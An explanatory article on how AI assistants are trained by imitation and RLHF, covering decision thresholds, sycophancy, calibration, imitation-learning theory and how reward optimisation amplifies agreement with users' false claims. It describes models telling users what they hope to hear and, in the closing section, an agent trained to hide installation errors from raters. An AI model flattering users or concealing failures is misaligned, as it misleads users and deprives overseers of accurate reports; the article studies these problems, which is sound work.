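# Training AI to imitate or please people, and training it to make good decisions

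## How AI assistants are trained, and what a good decision requires

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model, a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Its developer trains it in stages to answer questions and carry out requests. Early training teaches the model to reproduce text that people have written, and later training teaches it to produce answers that people rate highly. Neither aim is the same as judging correctly what is true and what to do. The difference is most visible when an assistant agrees with users who are mistaken, or expresses more confidence than its accuracy justifies.

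### From predicting text to answering questions

AI assistants are first trained to predict text. Developers run the model over a huge amount of text, mostly from the web, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Developers adjust the model step by step to lower this penalty, which produces a base model. This stage rewards the model for giving high probability to whatever people wrote, whether or not it was true or helpful.

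A base model continues text rather than answering questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training Llama 3.1 further, produced two sentences with Bush's name and the dates of his terms.

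Much of the change from a base model to an assistant comes from supervised fine-tuning. Developers gather requests with good answers attached and train the base model on them with the same next-token penalty, usually applied only to the answer's tokens. This is imitation learning, also known as behaviour cloning. The model is rewarded for matching what the demonstrator wrote, and it is rewarded just as much where the demonstrator was wrong or too sure.

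The procedure is modeled on InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022. OpenAI used the same methods for ChatGPT, with small changes to the data collection. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report hiring about 40 contractors and using their demonstrations to fine-tune GPT-3 on some 13,000 prompts. Demonstrations no longer have to come from people. Tülu 3 learned from about a million examples, most of them generated by other models, and much of the prose it imitated therefore came from AI assistants.

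### Learning what people prefer

Lambert observes that it is easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, and the next stage relies on this. Developers show people two or more answers to the same prompt and record which they prefer. These records are called preference data. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

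Most of the prompts in that exercise came from OpenAI's customers, so the labelers had to guess what somebody else had wanted. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness to the user during training. They asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations, explaining that these were what they really cared about. The chosen answer also only has to be better than the alternatives. Lambert points out that it is often incorrect, since every answer on offer may be wrong.

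People cannot score every answer a model produces in training, so developers fit a reward model to the preference data: a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The usual link between these numbers and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

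In words, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's. Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points means 88%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, with a penalty of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) for each pair. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on choices from some of their labelers and tested them on choices from the rest, the models predicted about 70% of the new labelers' choices, compared with 72% for the labelers they were trained on. The score r therefore summarizes fairly well how raters judge answers, but it reflects whether an answer is true only to the extent that raters noticed and cared.

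Reinforcement learning then turns the score into behaviour. The assistant generates answers to fresh prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores each answer, and the learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. In the standard form it maximises

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ fine-tuned model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from those of the model before this stage, and β sets the price of moving. Developers include the second term because the reward is a proxy: a model that chases it too hard can find answers that score well and are bad. The full sequence of preference data, reward model and reinforcement learning goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It rewards approval, meaning a rater's favourable judgement of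 an answer at the moment of reading. Whatever happens to a person who later follows the advice has no place in the formula.

Current training recipes have more steps. AI judges now supply many of the comparisons, often by checking answers against written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, or against a list of criteria for the particular prompt. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI comparison less than a cent. Developers have also added verifiable rewards, which a program computes by checking the result, for instance by running a test suite or comparing a sum with the known answer. Tülu 3 was trained with them on about 10,000 prompts, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, was trained with them on a large scale. These rewards suit work that a program can check, which excludes most advice about what a person should do.

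### What a good decision requires

Advising someone well requires a belief about what is likely to happen, an idea of how bad each possible error would be, and a rule for combining the two. *The Port-Royal Logic*, a French work of 1662 that Lambert cites among the roots of the field, held that one must consider both how probable and how great a good or an evil is. In the modern version, expected utility theory, the right choice is the one with the best average outcome, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability.

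Evidence comes in degrees, while many choices are a plain yes or no. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes the decision threshold as the link between them. The threshold is the probability above which acting has a lower expected cost than not acting, and it takes a few lines to derive. Let p be the probability that a danger is real, and count the right action in each case as costing nothing. Acting needlessly costs c_FP (a false positive). Failing to act when the danger is real costs c_FN (a false negative). Then:

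expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × c_FP

expected cost of not acting = p × c_FN

The two are equal when (1 − p) × c_FP = p × c_FN, and solving for p gives the threshold:

p* = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

Doctors know this result as the Pauker-Kassirer model. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write it as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Putting c_FN for B and c_FP for H gives the formula above. The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to H. It is 50% when both errors are equally bad, and falls towards zero when missing the danger is far worse. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, clinicians may treat for malaria even when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but want to be nearly certain of cancer before they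 start chemotherapy.

Patients differ in how much they mind the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease, so Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for this to the formula. They also show that the classic version counts the same harm twice when doctors define a disease by the event that treatment should prevent, such as a second blood clot.

Now suppose that a user describes a mole to an assistant and plainly hopes to hear that it is harmless. The chance that it is dangerous is 5%. A needless visit to the doctor costs 1 unit of money, time and worry, and a missed cancer costs 100. (The figures are invented, and a real case would need better ones.)

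| | Dangerous (5%) | Harmless (95%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| See a doctor | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Stay at home | 100 | 0 | 5 |

The threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. A 5% chance is well above it, and staying at home does more than five times as much harm on average as going. But the right decision depends on the harm of a missed case as well as its probability. If that harm were only 10, the threshold would be about 9%, and the same 5% chance would be a good reason to stay at home.

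Three assistants could all hold that 5% belief and still give different replies. One that imitates would produce what people commonly write in response to such a question, perhaps that it is usually nothing. That is true 95% of the time, but it doesn't lead the user to get checked. One built to please would say "you are fine", because that reply is most likely to earn a good rating from a user who hoped to hear it, and the user would give the rating long before any biopsy. One that makes sound decisions would say to have it checked. The first two reply differently from the third because they don't take the number 100 into account, and more medical knowledge would not change that, since all three already have the same knowledge.

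Training an AI to imitate people or win their approval can still lead to the right reply here. A dermatologist writing demonstrations would recommend the visit, and a careful rater would prefer an answer that recommended it. In both cases, the training reflects the harm of a missed cancer because a person took that harm into account.

### Sycophancy, calibration and overconfidence

The pleasing reply is an example of sycophancy, which means endorsing a user's claim, plan or self-image when the facts warrant correction or qualification. In everyday use the word implies a motive, and the dictionary entries collected in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) describe insincere praise of powerful people in the hope of some advantage. AI research has mostly dropped the motive and treats sycophancy as a pattern in models' outputs.

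It is hard to say exactly which replies are sycophantic. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a reply is sycophantic only if the user has given a cue, the reply shifts towards that cue, and the shift damages "epistemic integrity", which includes factual grounding, proper doubt and needed correction. Warmth, politeness and honest agreement do not count by themselves. "You are fine" meets all three conditions, since it shifts towards the user's hope, which is the cue, and leaves out the 5%. A kind reply that said most moles are harmless but still advised a visit would not be sycophantic, because it would not damage epistemic integrity. The test seems sensible, but Li, Barry and colleagues have so far tried it only in a pilot with 48 items.

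Researchers disagree about which behaviours count as sycophancy. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. About 94% of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. Most counted open flattery as sycophancy, but they were divided on softened criticism. This disagreement affects how models are ranked. SycEval, a benchmark that tests whether models give way to factual rebuttals, ranked Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it covered, while ELEPHANT, a benchmark of excessive validation in personal advice, ranked Gemini as the least. A sycophancy score therefore means little unless the reader knows which test produced it.

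Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. If a well-calibrated adviser gives each of a thousand moles a 5% chance of being dangerous, about fifty turn out to be dangerous. Calibration alone is of limited use, because an adviser who quoted the average rate for every mole would also be calibrated but would not help distinguish dangerous moles from harmless ones. Proper scoring rules, under which reporting one's true belief earns the best expected score, reward both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. Overconfidence is stated or implied confidence that exceeds accuracy. It can occur without any cue from the user, so an assistant can be overconfident without being sycophantic.

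A little overconfidence can do a lot of harm when the threshold for a decision is close to zero or one. "You are fine" implies near certainty when only 95% confidence was warranted, an excess of about five percentage points. In many settings nobody would notice, but here it lowers the user's estimate of the risk from 5% to below the 1% threshold, which reverses the decision.

### Where approval and good judgement coincide

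People generally don't like bad answers, so training an AI to please them can also improve its answers, as the InstructGPT results show. Labelers preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to that of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. On tasks such as summarising a given text, where the answer should contain only information from that text, the InstructGPT models made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It probably helped that labelers could check these answers against the source text.

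The same results contain an early sign of the limits of training on people's preferences. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the InstructGPT models generally gave more truthful and informative answers than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues report one exception, the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which did slightly worse than a plain GPT-3 of the same size even though labelers had preferred it to a much larger model.

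A more recent study, Naveed and Fain's *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), gave GPT-5.4-mini different standing instructions and measured its accuracy on TruthfulQA while a simulated user pressed it to change its answers. It scored 81.9% when told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when told to agree and validate. About 400 people then used these versions to discuss policy questions or improve emails they had written. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, though the study detected no difference in the quality of the emails. Participants were marking down the manner of an assistant told to disagree when it had reason to. They were not choosing between true and false answers, because the ratings and the accuracy scores come from different tasks.

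## Theoretical arguments about copying human answers

Theoretical work gives several reasons why a model trained on good human answers may answer worse than the people who wrote them. There is also a proof that an imitator can do better than everyone it copied, so the case against imitation holds only under certain conditions, which need to be stated.

### When the demonstrator knows more than the model

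Leo Gao's *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021), a short post on an AI safety forum, starts from the fact that demonstrators and models know different things. People who know a fact state it without hedging or looking it up. A model that copies them learns to state similar facts in the same way, including ones it can only guess.

Suppose local historians write the example answers, including answers to questions about when a village's bridge opened. The historians know these dates and simply give them. The model has read enough to narrow each date to four years, which it rates as equally likely. The table shows the average training penalty, the negative logarithm introduced earlier, for three ways the model could spread its probability.

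| Each of the four years | "I don't know" | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0% | 1.39 |
| 20% | 20% | 1.61 |
| 12.5% | 50% | 2.08 |

No historian wrote "I don't know", so any probability the model gives that answer increases its training penalty. Training therefore pushes the model towards the top row, where it always names a year and is right one time in four. If a right date is worth 1 to the user and a wrong one −1, these answers are worth −0.5 on average. Giving no answer, which is worth 0, would be better, but the training penalty does not include these values.

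In one sense the model is perfectly calibrated, because it gives each year a 25% probability and each year is correct 25% of the time. But the user sees only a single date stated flatly, and that statement is overconfident. If one historian in ten had forgotten the date and said so, the model would say "I don't know" about a tenth of the time, which reflects how many historians forgot the date rather than how uncertain the model is.

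Gao explains the behaviour with a standard identity:

P(answer) = Σ_h P(answer | h) × P(h)

Here h is the information the demonstrator had and the model lacks. Drawing an answer from the left-hand side is equivalent to guessing a value of h and then writing as someone who had observed it would. The output does not reveal the guess. Conversely, a model that has more information than its demonstrators will ask needless questions and then ignore the answers. A difference in skill can also cause a mismatch, even when no facts are hidden. For example, a model that is worse at mental arithmetic than the people it copies will use a calculator too rarely.

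In principle, developers could avoid the problem by giving the model everything the demonstrators knew, but Gao considers this impractical because people leave so much unsaid. Developers could also write "I don't know" into the examples wherever the model hasn't learned the answer, but they would first have to find out what it has learned. The argument is sound for the case described. How much it matters in a real assistant has to be tested, and researchers have studied this by fine-tuning models on facts the models had not already learned.

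### Taking its own guesses as evidence

Once a model has written a guess, the guess becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next word. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses a simple game to show how this can go wrong. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records omit what the expert knew. Every box opened in the records contains a prize, so the model learns, correctly, that if an expert opens box 1, the prize is in box 1.

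Then the model plays by itself. It has no information and picks a box at random. Having picked box 1, it predicts a prize with certainty, because that is what always followed in the records. The right prediction is one half:

P(prize | box 1) = 1, but P(prize | do(box 1)) = 1/2

The notation do(…) marks a choice the model made itself. Unlike an expert's choice, the model's own random choice gives no information about the boxes.

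The mistake can also stop a model from learning by experience. In another example from Ortega and colleagues, the best of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model tries machine 3, which it gives a 20% chance of being the best. If it counts its own choice as an expert's, that probability rises to 60% before the result of the play is known. If the machine then pays nothing, the probability falls to 33%, which is still higher than at the start. Without the mistake, the losing play would have cut it to about 8%. In the three sample runs printed for each version, two runs with the mistake settled on a poor machine, while all three without it found the best one.

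*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example closer to an assistant's work. A model that is unsure who wrote a research paper guesses "Maxwell". It then treats that name in its own text as evidence that Maxwell is the author, and writes sentences consistent with that. In the same way, a model that had picked a year for the bridge might then name the mayor who opened it.

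A larger model trained on more of the same data would still show this effect, because the model in these examples already predicts its training data as well as possible. The effect is small, however, when the conversation reveals most of what the expert knew. It should therefore be smaller when an assistant summarises a document the user supplied than when it answers from memory.

Douglas and colleagues also tested further training on the model's own attempts as a remedy. They used a padlock game with 15 switches. The experts in the training games knew the whole code, but part of it changed from game to game, so the model could not learn that part. After copying the experts, the model was far too confident that its attempts would open the lock. Training on its own games, with failures labelled as failures, reduced a measure of the gap between its predictions and the truth from 1.39 to 0.18.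 Its success rate barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, so the extra training had largely removed the overconfidence without teaching the model the code. RLHF also trains a model on its own outputs and might help in the same way, although human ratings are less reliable than the padlock game's labels, which were always accurate.

### Errors that compound

Many tasks take a series of actions, and an early mistake changes the situation for all the later ones. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that an imitator's losses can then grow with the square of the task's length, because the demonstrations may not show how to recover from a mistake. In a racing game, which was one of their experiments, recordings of a demonstrator who never leaves the track contain no examples of getting back onto it.

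*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) derives how an imitator's loss can grow with the square of the task's length. It assumes that the imitator errs with probability ε at each step until its first error, then fails at every later step. In a task of T steps, the first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and the imitator loses that step and all later ones, T − t + 1 in total. Summing over t gives an expected loss of roughly εT²/2 steps when errors are rare. With a 1% error rate, the imitator loses on average about half a step in a 10-step task and 37 steps in a 100-step task. An imitator that recovered immediately would lose 0.1 steps in the shorter task and 1 step in the longer one.

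One solution is to let the learner act and have the expert say what they would have done in each situation it reaches. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) turned this into an algorithm called DAgger. The learner's losses then grow only in proportion to the length of the task, provided an expert could recover from the learner's mistakes within a few steps.

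*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) weakened the original argument by analysing imitation with the logarithmic penalty that language models use. The analysis assumes that the learner can represent the expert's behaviour and applies one rule throughout the task. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the losses of a learner trained on fixed recordings of the expert grow only in proportion to the task's length. They need not grow at all if the whole task has a fixed maximum reward, such as one point for a correct final answer. Without further assumptions, consulting the expert during training brings no improvement. Quadratic growth can return when the expert's behaviour is partly random, so compounding remains a risk under certain conditions. The analysis also assumes that the learner and the expert see the same situation, so its results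 do not apply to the historians and their bridges.

### Copying an expert who makes slips

Foster and colleagues guarantee that the imitator will do nearly as well as a demonstrator who sometimes slips. Developers would usually prefer the imitator to do what the demonstrator meant to do. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, June 2026) studies this problem. At each step, the expert takes the intended action with probability 1 − η and otherwise takes an action drawn from a noise distribution. The learner's goal is to match the expert without the noise.

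This is very hard to do from fixed recordings. In the worst case, the number of recordings needed grows in proportion to (1 − η)^−(H+2), where H is the number of steps, even if the learner knows exactly what the noise looks like. As a rough illustration, if the expert slips at 5% of steps, about one 100-step recording in 170 contains no slip, and about one 200-step recording in 28,500. A slip changes the situation, so the rest of the recording may reveal little about what the expert would have done on the intended path.

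In online training, the learner acts and the noisy expert gives a fresh answer in every situation the learner reaches, so an early slip by the expert doesn't spoil the later answers. The number of rounds needed then grows at most polynomially with length, rather than exponentially. If the learner does not know the noise, the proof also requires that the expert's intended behaviour is deterministic and that the intended action remains the most likely one at every step. Scattered typing errors satisfy this last requirement, but it fails if most demonstrators share a misconception.

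Sriraman and colleagues tested the idea by training small models to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out each step. The teacher was another model, whose output they corrupted at 20% of tokens and completely after its first error. Students learned nothing from this teacher through supervised fine-tuning or standard on-policy distillation, in which the student writes and the teacher scores what it wrote. With the researchers' own variant, in which the student always writes its most probable token, the student reached perfect accuracy. When the teacher was clean, students learned fastest through supervised fine-tuning. On school mathematics problems, one version of the new method still taught the student something when the teacher was so noisy that it scored 0%. Because the models were small and the noise was artificial, the experiments show that the effect exists but not how large it is in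 ordinary fine-tuning data. Online training is also harder to arrange with human teachers, who would have to correct the student's drafts during training.

### How an imitator can beat everyone it copied

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) give the best counter-argument in *Transcendence*, though they begin with a result that favours the critics. If a model exactly reproduces its experts' mixture of answers, its average score equals the average of theirs, so it cannot exceed the best expert's.

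Developers can get around this by lowering the temperature, a setting they choose when the model generates text. At temperature 1, the model draws answers in proportion to the probabilities it learned. At a temperature close to 0, it almost always gives the most probable answer. When many experts have answered the same question, the most probable answer is the one that most of them gave, so a low temperature works like a majority vote.

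Take three experts who answer yes-or-no questions, each right 60% of the time, with independent errors:

- all three are right: 0.6³ = 21.6%
- exactly two are right: 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2%
- the majority is right: 21.6% + 43.2% = 64.8%

A model trained on all of these experts' answers would be right 60% of the time at temperature 1. Near temperature 0 it would be right 64.8% of the time, which is more often than any of the experts. With 101 such experts, its accuracy near temperature 0 would be about 98%.

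Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess, using games from the website Lichess. They trained each model on only the moves and results of games between players rated below a ceiling. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with ceilings of 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500. Lowering the temperature improved the chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players make different blunders at critical moments, and that a vote removes them. The model with a ceiling of 1500 did not surpass its players. Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players' moves vary less, leaving fewer individual errors to cancel out. They also say that removing errors in this way is not evidence of new reasoning.

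This proof doesn't contradict the noisy-expert result. It assumes that the learner has unlimited data and is tested only on inputs the experts could also have answered, whereas Sriraman and colleagues count how much data a long task requires.

### When most of the experts share an error

The vote works only if the errors are at least partly independent. Suppose two of the three experts learned from the same faulty textbook and always give the same answer, which is right 60% of the time. Their shared answer always wins the vote, so the majority is also right 60% of the time and the gain disappears. That would not change even if the third expert were right 90% of the time, and the imitator would then be much worse than the best person it copied.

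The effect can be more drastic on a single question. If 70% of writers repeat a misconception and 30% give the correct answer, a model that imitates them will give the correct answer 30% of the time at temperature 1 and almost never near temperature 0.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, accept that people who are not experts in a subject often share misconceptions about it. But they describe another way imitation can succeed: people may write more about what they know. They tested this with invented facts and simulated experts, each of whom knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough experts who kept mostly to their own subjects, the trained model's answers were almost all correct. A model can also combine facts from different experts, though less reliably. On questions that needed two facts no single expert knew, a model scored 34%, compared with 20%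 for simple guessing strategies, and over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. A simulation can't show whether the people who write most about a real subject are the ones who know most about it.

### Applying the arguments to an assistant

Majority voting does not help in the bridge example, because the historians all agree and only the model is uncertain. At a low temperature, the model would still give one of its four years, stated just as firmly and with the same one-in-four chance of being right. An imitator can therefore be more accurate than any of its demonstrators and still be overconfident wherever they had information it lacks.

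A vote among recommendations also inherits the way most people weigh the consequences. For the user with the mole, a low temperature makes the majority's advice nearly certain, whether that is to see a doctor or not to worry. (Yoshua Bengio's objection to imitation is a separate one, about the goals a model may copy from people.)

Theory does not determine how often assistants lack knowledge that their demonstrators had, or how much people's errors overlap on the questions users ask. Both have to be measured. It is also unclear from theory how much later training repairs the problems that copying causes. Gao expected reinforcement learning to encourage calibration, because a consistently overconfident model earns less reward. That holds only if confident errors lower the reward, which human ratings do not guarantee.

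## Theoretical arguments about rewarding human approval

RLHF makes high-scoring answers more common, so it corrects a model's errors only where raters penalize them. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) examine what happens where raters don't, using prompts in which the user states or implies something false. They first take the reward as given and analyze how training against it changes a model's answers, then trace the reward back to the people who supplied the preference data.

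### How training shifts the mix of answers

The training objective is the one given earlier, but Shapira and colleagues write the price of moving away from the starting model (the model as it was before this stage) as 1/β. A larger β therefore means stronger optimisation here, the reverse of its meaning in the earlier formula. If training found the best possible trade-off, each answer's probability would become

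new probability = old probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Training in this idealised form only reweights answers that the starting model could already give.

Suppose a user makes a false claim. The starting model agrees with it 40% of the time and corrects it 60% of the time. Agreement earns a reward of 1 and correction earns 0.5. At β = 2:

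- agreement: 0.4 × exp(2 × 1) = 2.96
- correction: 0.6 × exp(2 × 0.5) = 1.63
- share of answers that agree: 2.96 / (2.96 + 1.63) = 64%

At β = 4 the share is 83%. Corrections become rarer even though they earn a positive reward throughout, because only the gap between the two rewards matters.

The general result is a theorem about covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. For any feature g of an answer,

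change in the average of g = Cov(g, exp(β × reward)) / Z

with the covariance taken over the starting model's answers. If g is 1 for agreement and 0 for correction, this becomes

change in agreement = p(1 − p) × (m_agree − m_correct) / Z

Here p is the starting rate of agreement, and each m is the average of exp(β × reward) among answers of that type. In the example, agreement rises by 0.4 × 0.6 × (7.39 − 2.72) / 4.59 = 0.24, from 40% to 64%. Agreement grows exactly when m_agree is larger than m_correct.

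The proof doesn't depend on what g measures. If g marks unhedged answers, and those answers have the higher m, the same formula describes how overconfidence grows.

The factor p(1 − p) is zero when the starting model always agrees or never does, because there is then nothing to reweight. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes, is effectively safe from this kind of amplification. A model that is only nearly certain is less protected. With the same rewards, a model that starts at 1% agreement reaches about 3% at β = 2 and 7% at β = 4, but 60% at β = 10. The model must also stay certain after reading the user's false claim, and one that answers a neutral question correctly every time may still waver when the user suggests a wrong answer.

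So far, rewards have not varied among agreeing answers or among corrections. Real scores do vary, and strong optimisation favours the highest ones. Suppose that agreement always earns 1, while nine in ten corrections earn 0 and the tenth, an unusually good one, earns 3. Agreement has the higher average reward, and at β = 0.5 its share of answers rises from 40% to 45%. At β = 2 its share falls to 11%, because the few corrections that earn 3 dominate. A few very high-scoring flattering answers would have the opposite effect. The average reward gap therefore predicts the direction of change only when optimisation is weak.

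Best-of-N sampling has the same effect without further training. The system generates N answers and returns the one the reward model scores highest. With the original rewards of 1 and 0.5, the user gets an agreeing answer whenever at least one of the N agrees. The chance of that is 1 − 0.6^N, or 64% for two answers and 87% for four.

### How raters' bias enters the reward

Optimisation amplifies a gap in reward between agreeing and correcting answers but does not create it. In RLHF, the gap comes from raters' comparisons of such answers. Shapira and colleagues define the bias as the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, averaged over these pairs. They prove that if raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and the data are unlimited, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when the bias is positive (Theorem 4). In their proof, the bias equals the reward gap.

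The gap of 0.5 in the example corresponds to raters who prefer agreement in 62% of comparisons, since 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)) = 0.62. Even with this small bias, training at β = 4 produces a model that agrees 83% of the time.

The bias is an average of log-odds, so a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so crude that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters then prefer agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are slightly negative (about −0.09), so weak optimisation would make agreement rarer.

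Real choices need not fit the Bradley-Terry model. In one of the paper's constructed cases they don't, and a positive bias produces a reward that favours correction. Theorem 5 limits how far this can go. If every choice probability, actual or predicted, lies between δ and 1 − δ, then

reward gap ≥ bias − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting choices between agreeing and correcting answers. With δ = 0.1 and an average error of three percentage points, the subtraction is 0.33, so a bias of 0.5 still guarantees a gap of at least 0.17.

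Raters might favour agreement for two reasons. An agreeing answer can seem kinder or more supportive, even to a rater who knows that the user is wrong. A rater may also share the user's misconception and so think the agreeing answer is correct. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the second effect is greatest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as happens when users click a thumbs-up button. Balancing the data between opposing opinions would not remove either effect, since raters could favour agreement with users on both sides.

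If raters reliably notice false claims and reward corrections, the bias is negative and weak optimisation reduces sycophancy. How often real raters do this has to be measured, but Shapira and colleagues cite earlier evidence that raters tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs.

### A penalty for agreement

One remedy is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false claim. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from growing is

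λ = max(0, (1/β) × log(m_agree / m_correct))

In the worked example, λ is 0.5 at any β, so the penalty cancels the reward gap and agreement stays at 40%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all models that agree no more often than the starting model, the one trained this way is closest in KL divergence to the model ordinary RLHF would have produced. The penalty doesn't change the ranking among agreeing answers or among corrections, so it should preserve much of what RLHF teaches about clarity and tone.

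The penalty is meant to prevent an increase, so it does not reduce the original 40%. It also requires a developer to recognise agreement and to know that the user's claim is false, both of which are hard. Agreement can be as subtle as selective emphasis, and training against an imperfect detector may teach the model to agree in ways the detector misses. A developer who could reliably identify false claims would already have most of what they need to reward true answers directly. If the penalty applied to all agreement, it would discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right.

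Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that keeps agreement from rising on average. They did not train a model with either penalty, but they cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman that reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward.

### What public reward models favour

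Shapira and colleagues also measured how often reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions from an existing sycophancy test, in versions where the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate, then scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

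On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had a higher average score than the correcting answers. The figure was similar for all three reward models, which had between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters.

The researchers then divided the prompts by whether agreement or correction scored higher, and applied best-of-N sampling to a separate fine-tuned model. Sycophancy rose with N on prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on those where correction had. This supports the predicted direction of change, although the researchers used the same reward model to sort the prompts and to select the answers. The fine-tuned model also became more sycophantic after reinforcement learning.

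The scores may partly reflect style. An instruction to support the user tends to produce an encouraging, unhedged answer, and a reward model could score that style higher whether or not the answer agrees with the user. Developers of commercial assistants often use larger, private reward models, and the proportion could differ for those.

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) doubt that better rewards would be enough. They model an AI as an agent that learns from the results of its own actions but can consider only a limited set of theories about the world. If none of those theories separates approval from accuracy, the agent takes approval for agreeing as evidence that agreeing is accurate, so it keeps agreeing. Xu and colleagues report that experiments on six model families matched their predictions. Their theory assumes that the agent forms beliefs and then chooses the best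 action given those beliefs. Standard RLHF instead directly raises the probability of high-scoring answers, so the theory may apply better to an assistant adapting to a user within a conversation than to training.

### Raters who see only part of the work

Even raters who don't prefer answers that agree with them can reward the wrong behaviour if they cannot see everything the system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses a rater who sees part of an AI agent's work, forms a belief about the rest, and tends to prefer whichever attempt seems better given that belief.

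In one of their examples, an agent installing software can hide the error messages. Suppose, using invented values, that an attempt works half the time, and that success is worth 6 and always appears in the log. A failure is worth −5 if the log shows the error and −6 if the agent hides it, because the user then doesn't know about the problem. Skipping the installation is worth 0. When the log shows neither success nor an error, the rater thinks it equally likely that the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure, and so values that outcome at −3.

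| | True average value | Average value as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Try, and show errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Try, and hide errors | 0 | 1.5 |
| Skip | 0 | −3 |

RLHF would train the agent to hide errors, unless the rater believed that more than five in six silent logs hid a failure. In that case, the rater would rate a silent log below a visible error.

A rater who is too suspicious causes a different problem. In another example, a successful installation normally produces no message, but the agent can choose to produce a long log that the user would rather not read. A rater who assumes that silence means the agent skipped the work will reward the log.

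Lang and colleagues call these two outcomes deceptive inflation and overjustification. In deceptive inflation, the agent's behaviour looks better to the rater than some reference behaviour, and the rater overestimates it by more. In overjustification, the rater underestimates the agent's behaviour by less than the reference behaviour, but its true value is lower. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

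They prove that at least one of the two must occur whenever the best-looking behaviour differs from the truly best one, in the sense that neither is also best by the other standard. The proof assumes that what the rater sees is completely determined by what happened. The reason can be seen from an identity that holds on average:

apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate

If an AI switches from the behaviour that is truly best to the one that looks best to people, the true value falls and the apparent value rises. People must therefore overestimate the second behaviour more than the first, or underestimate it less.

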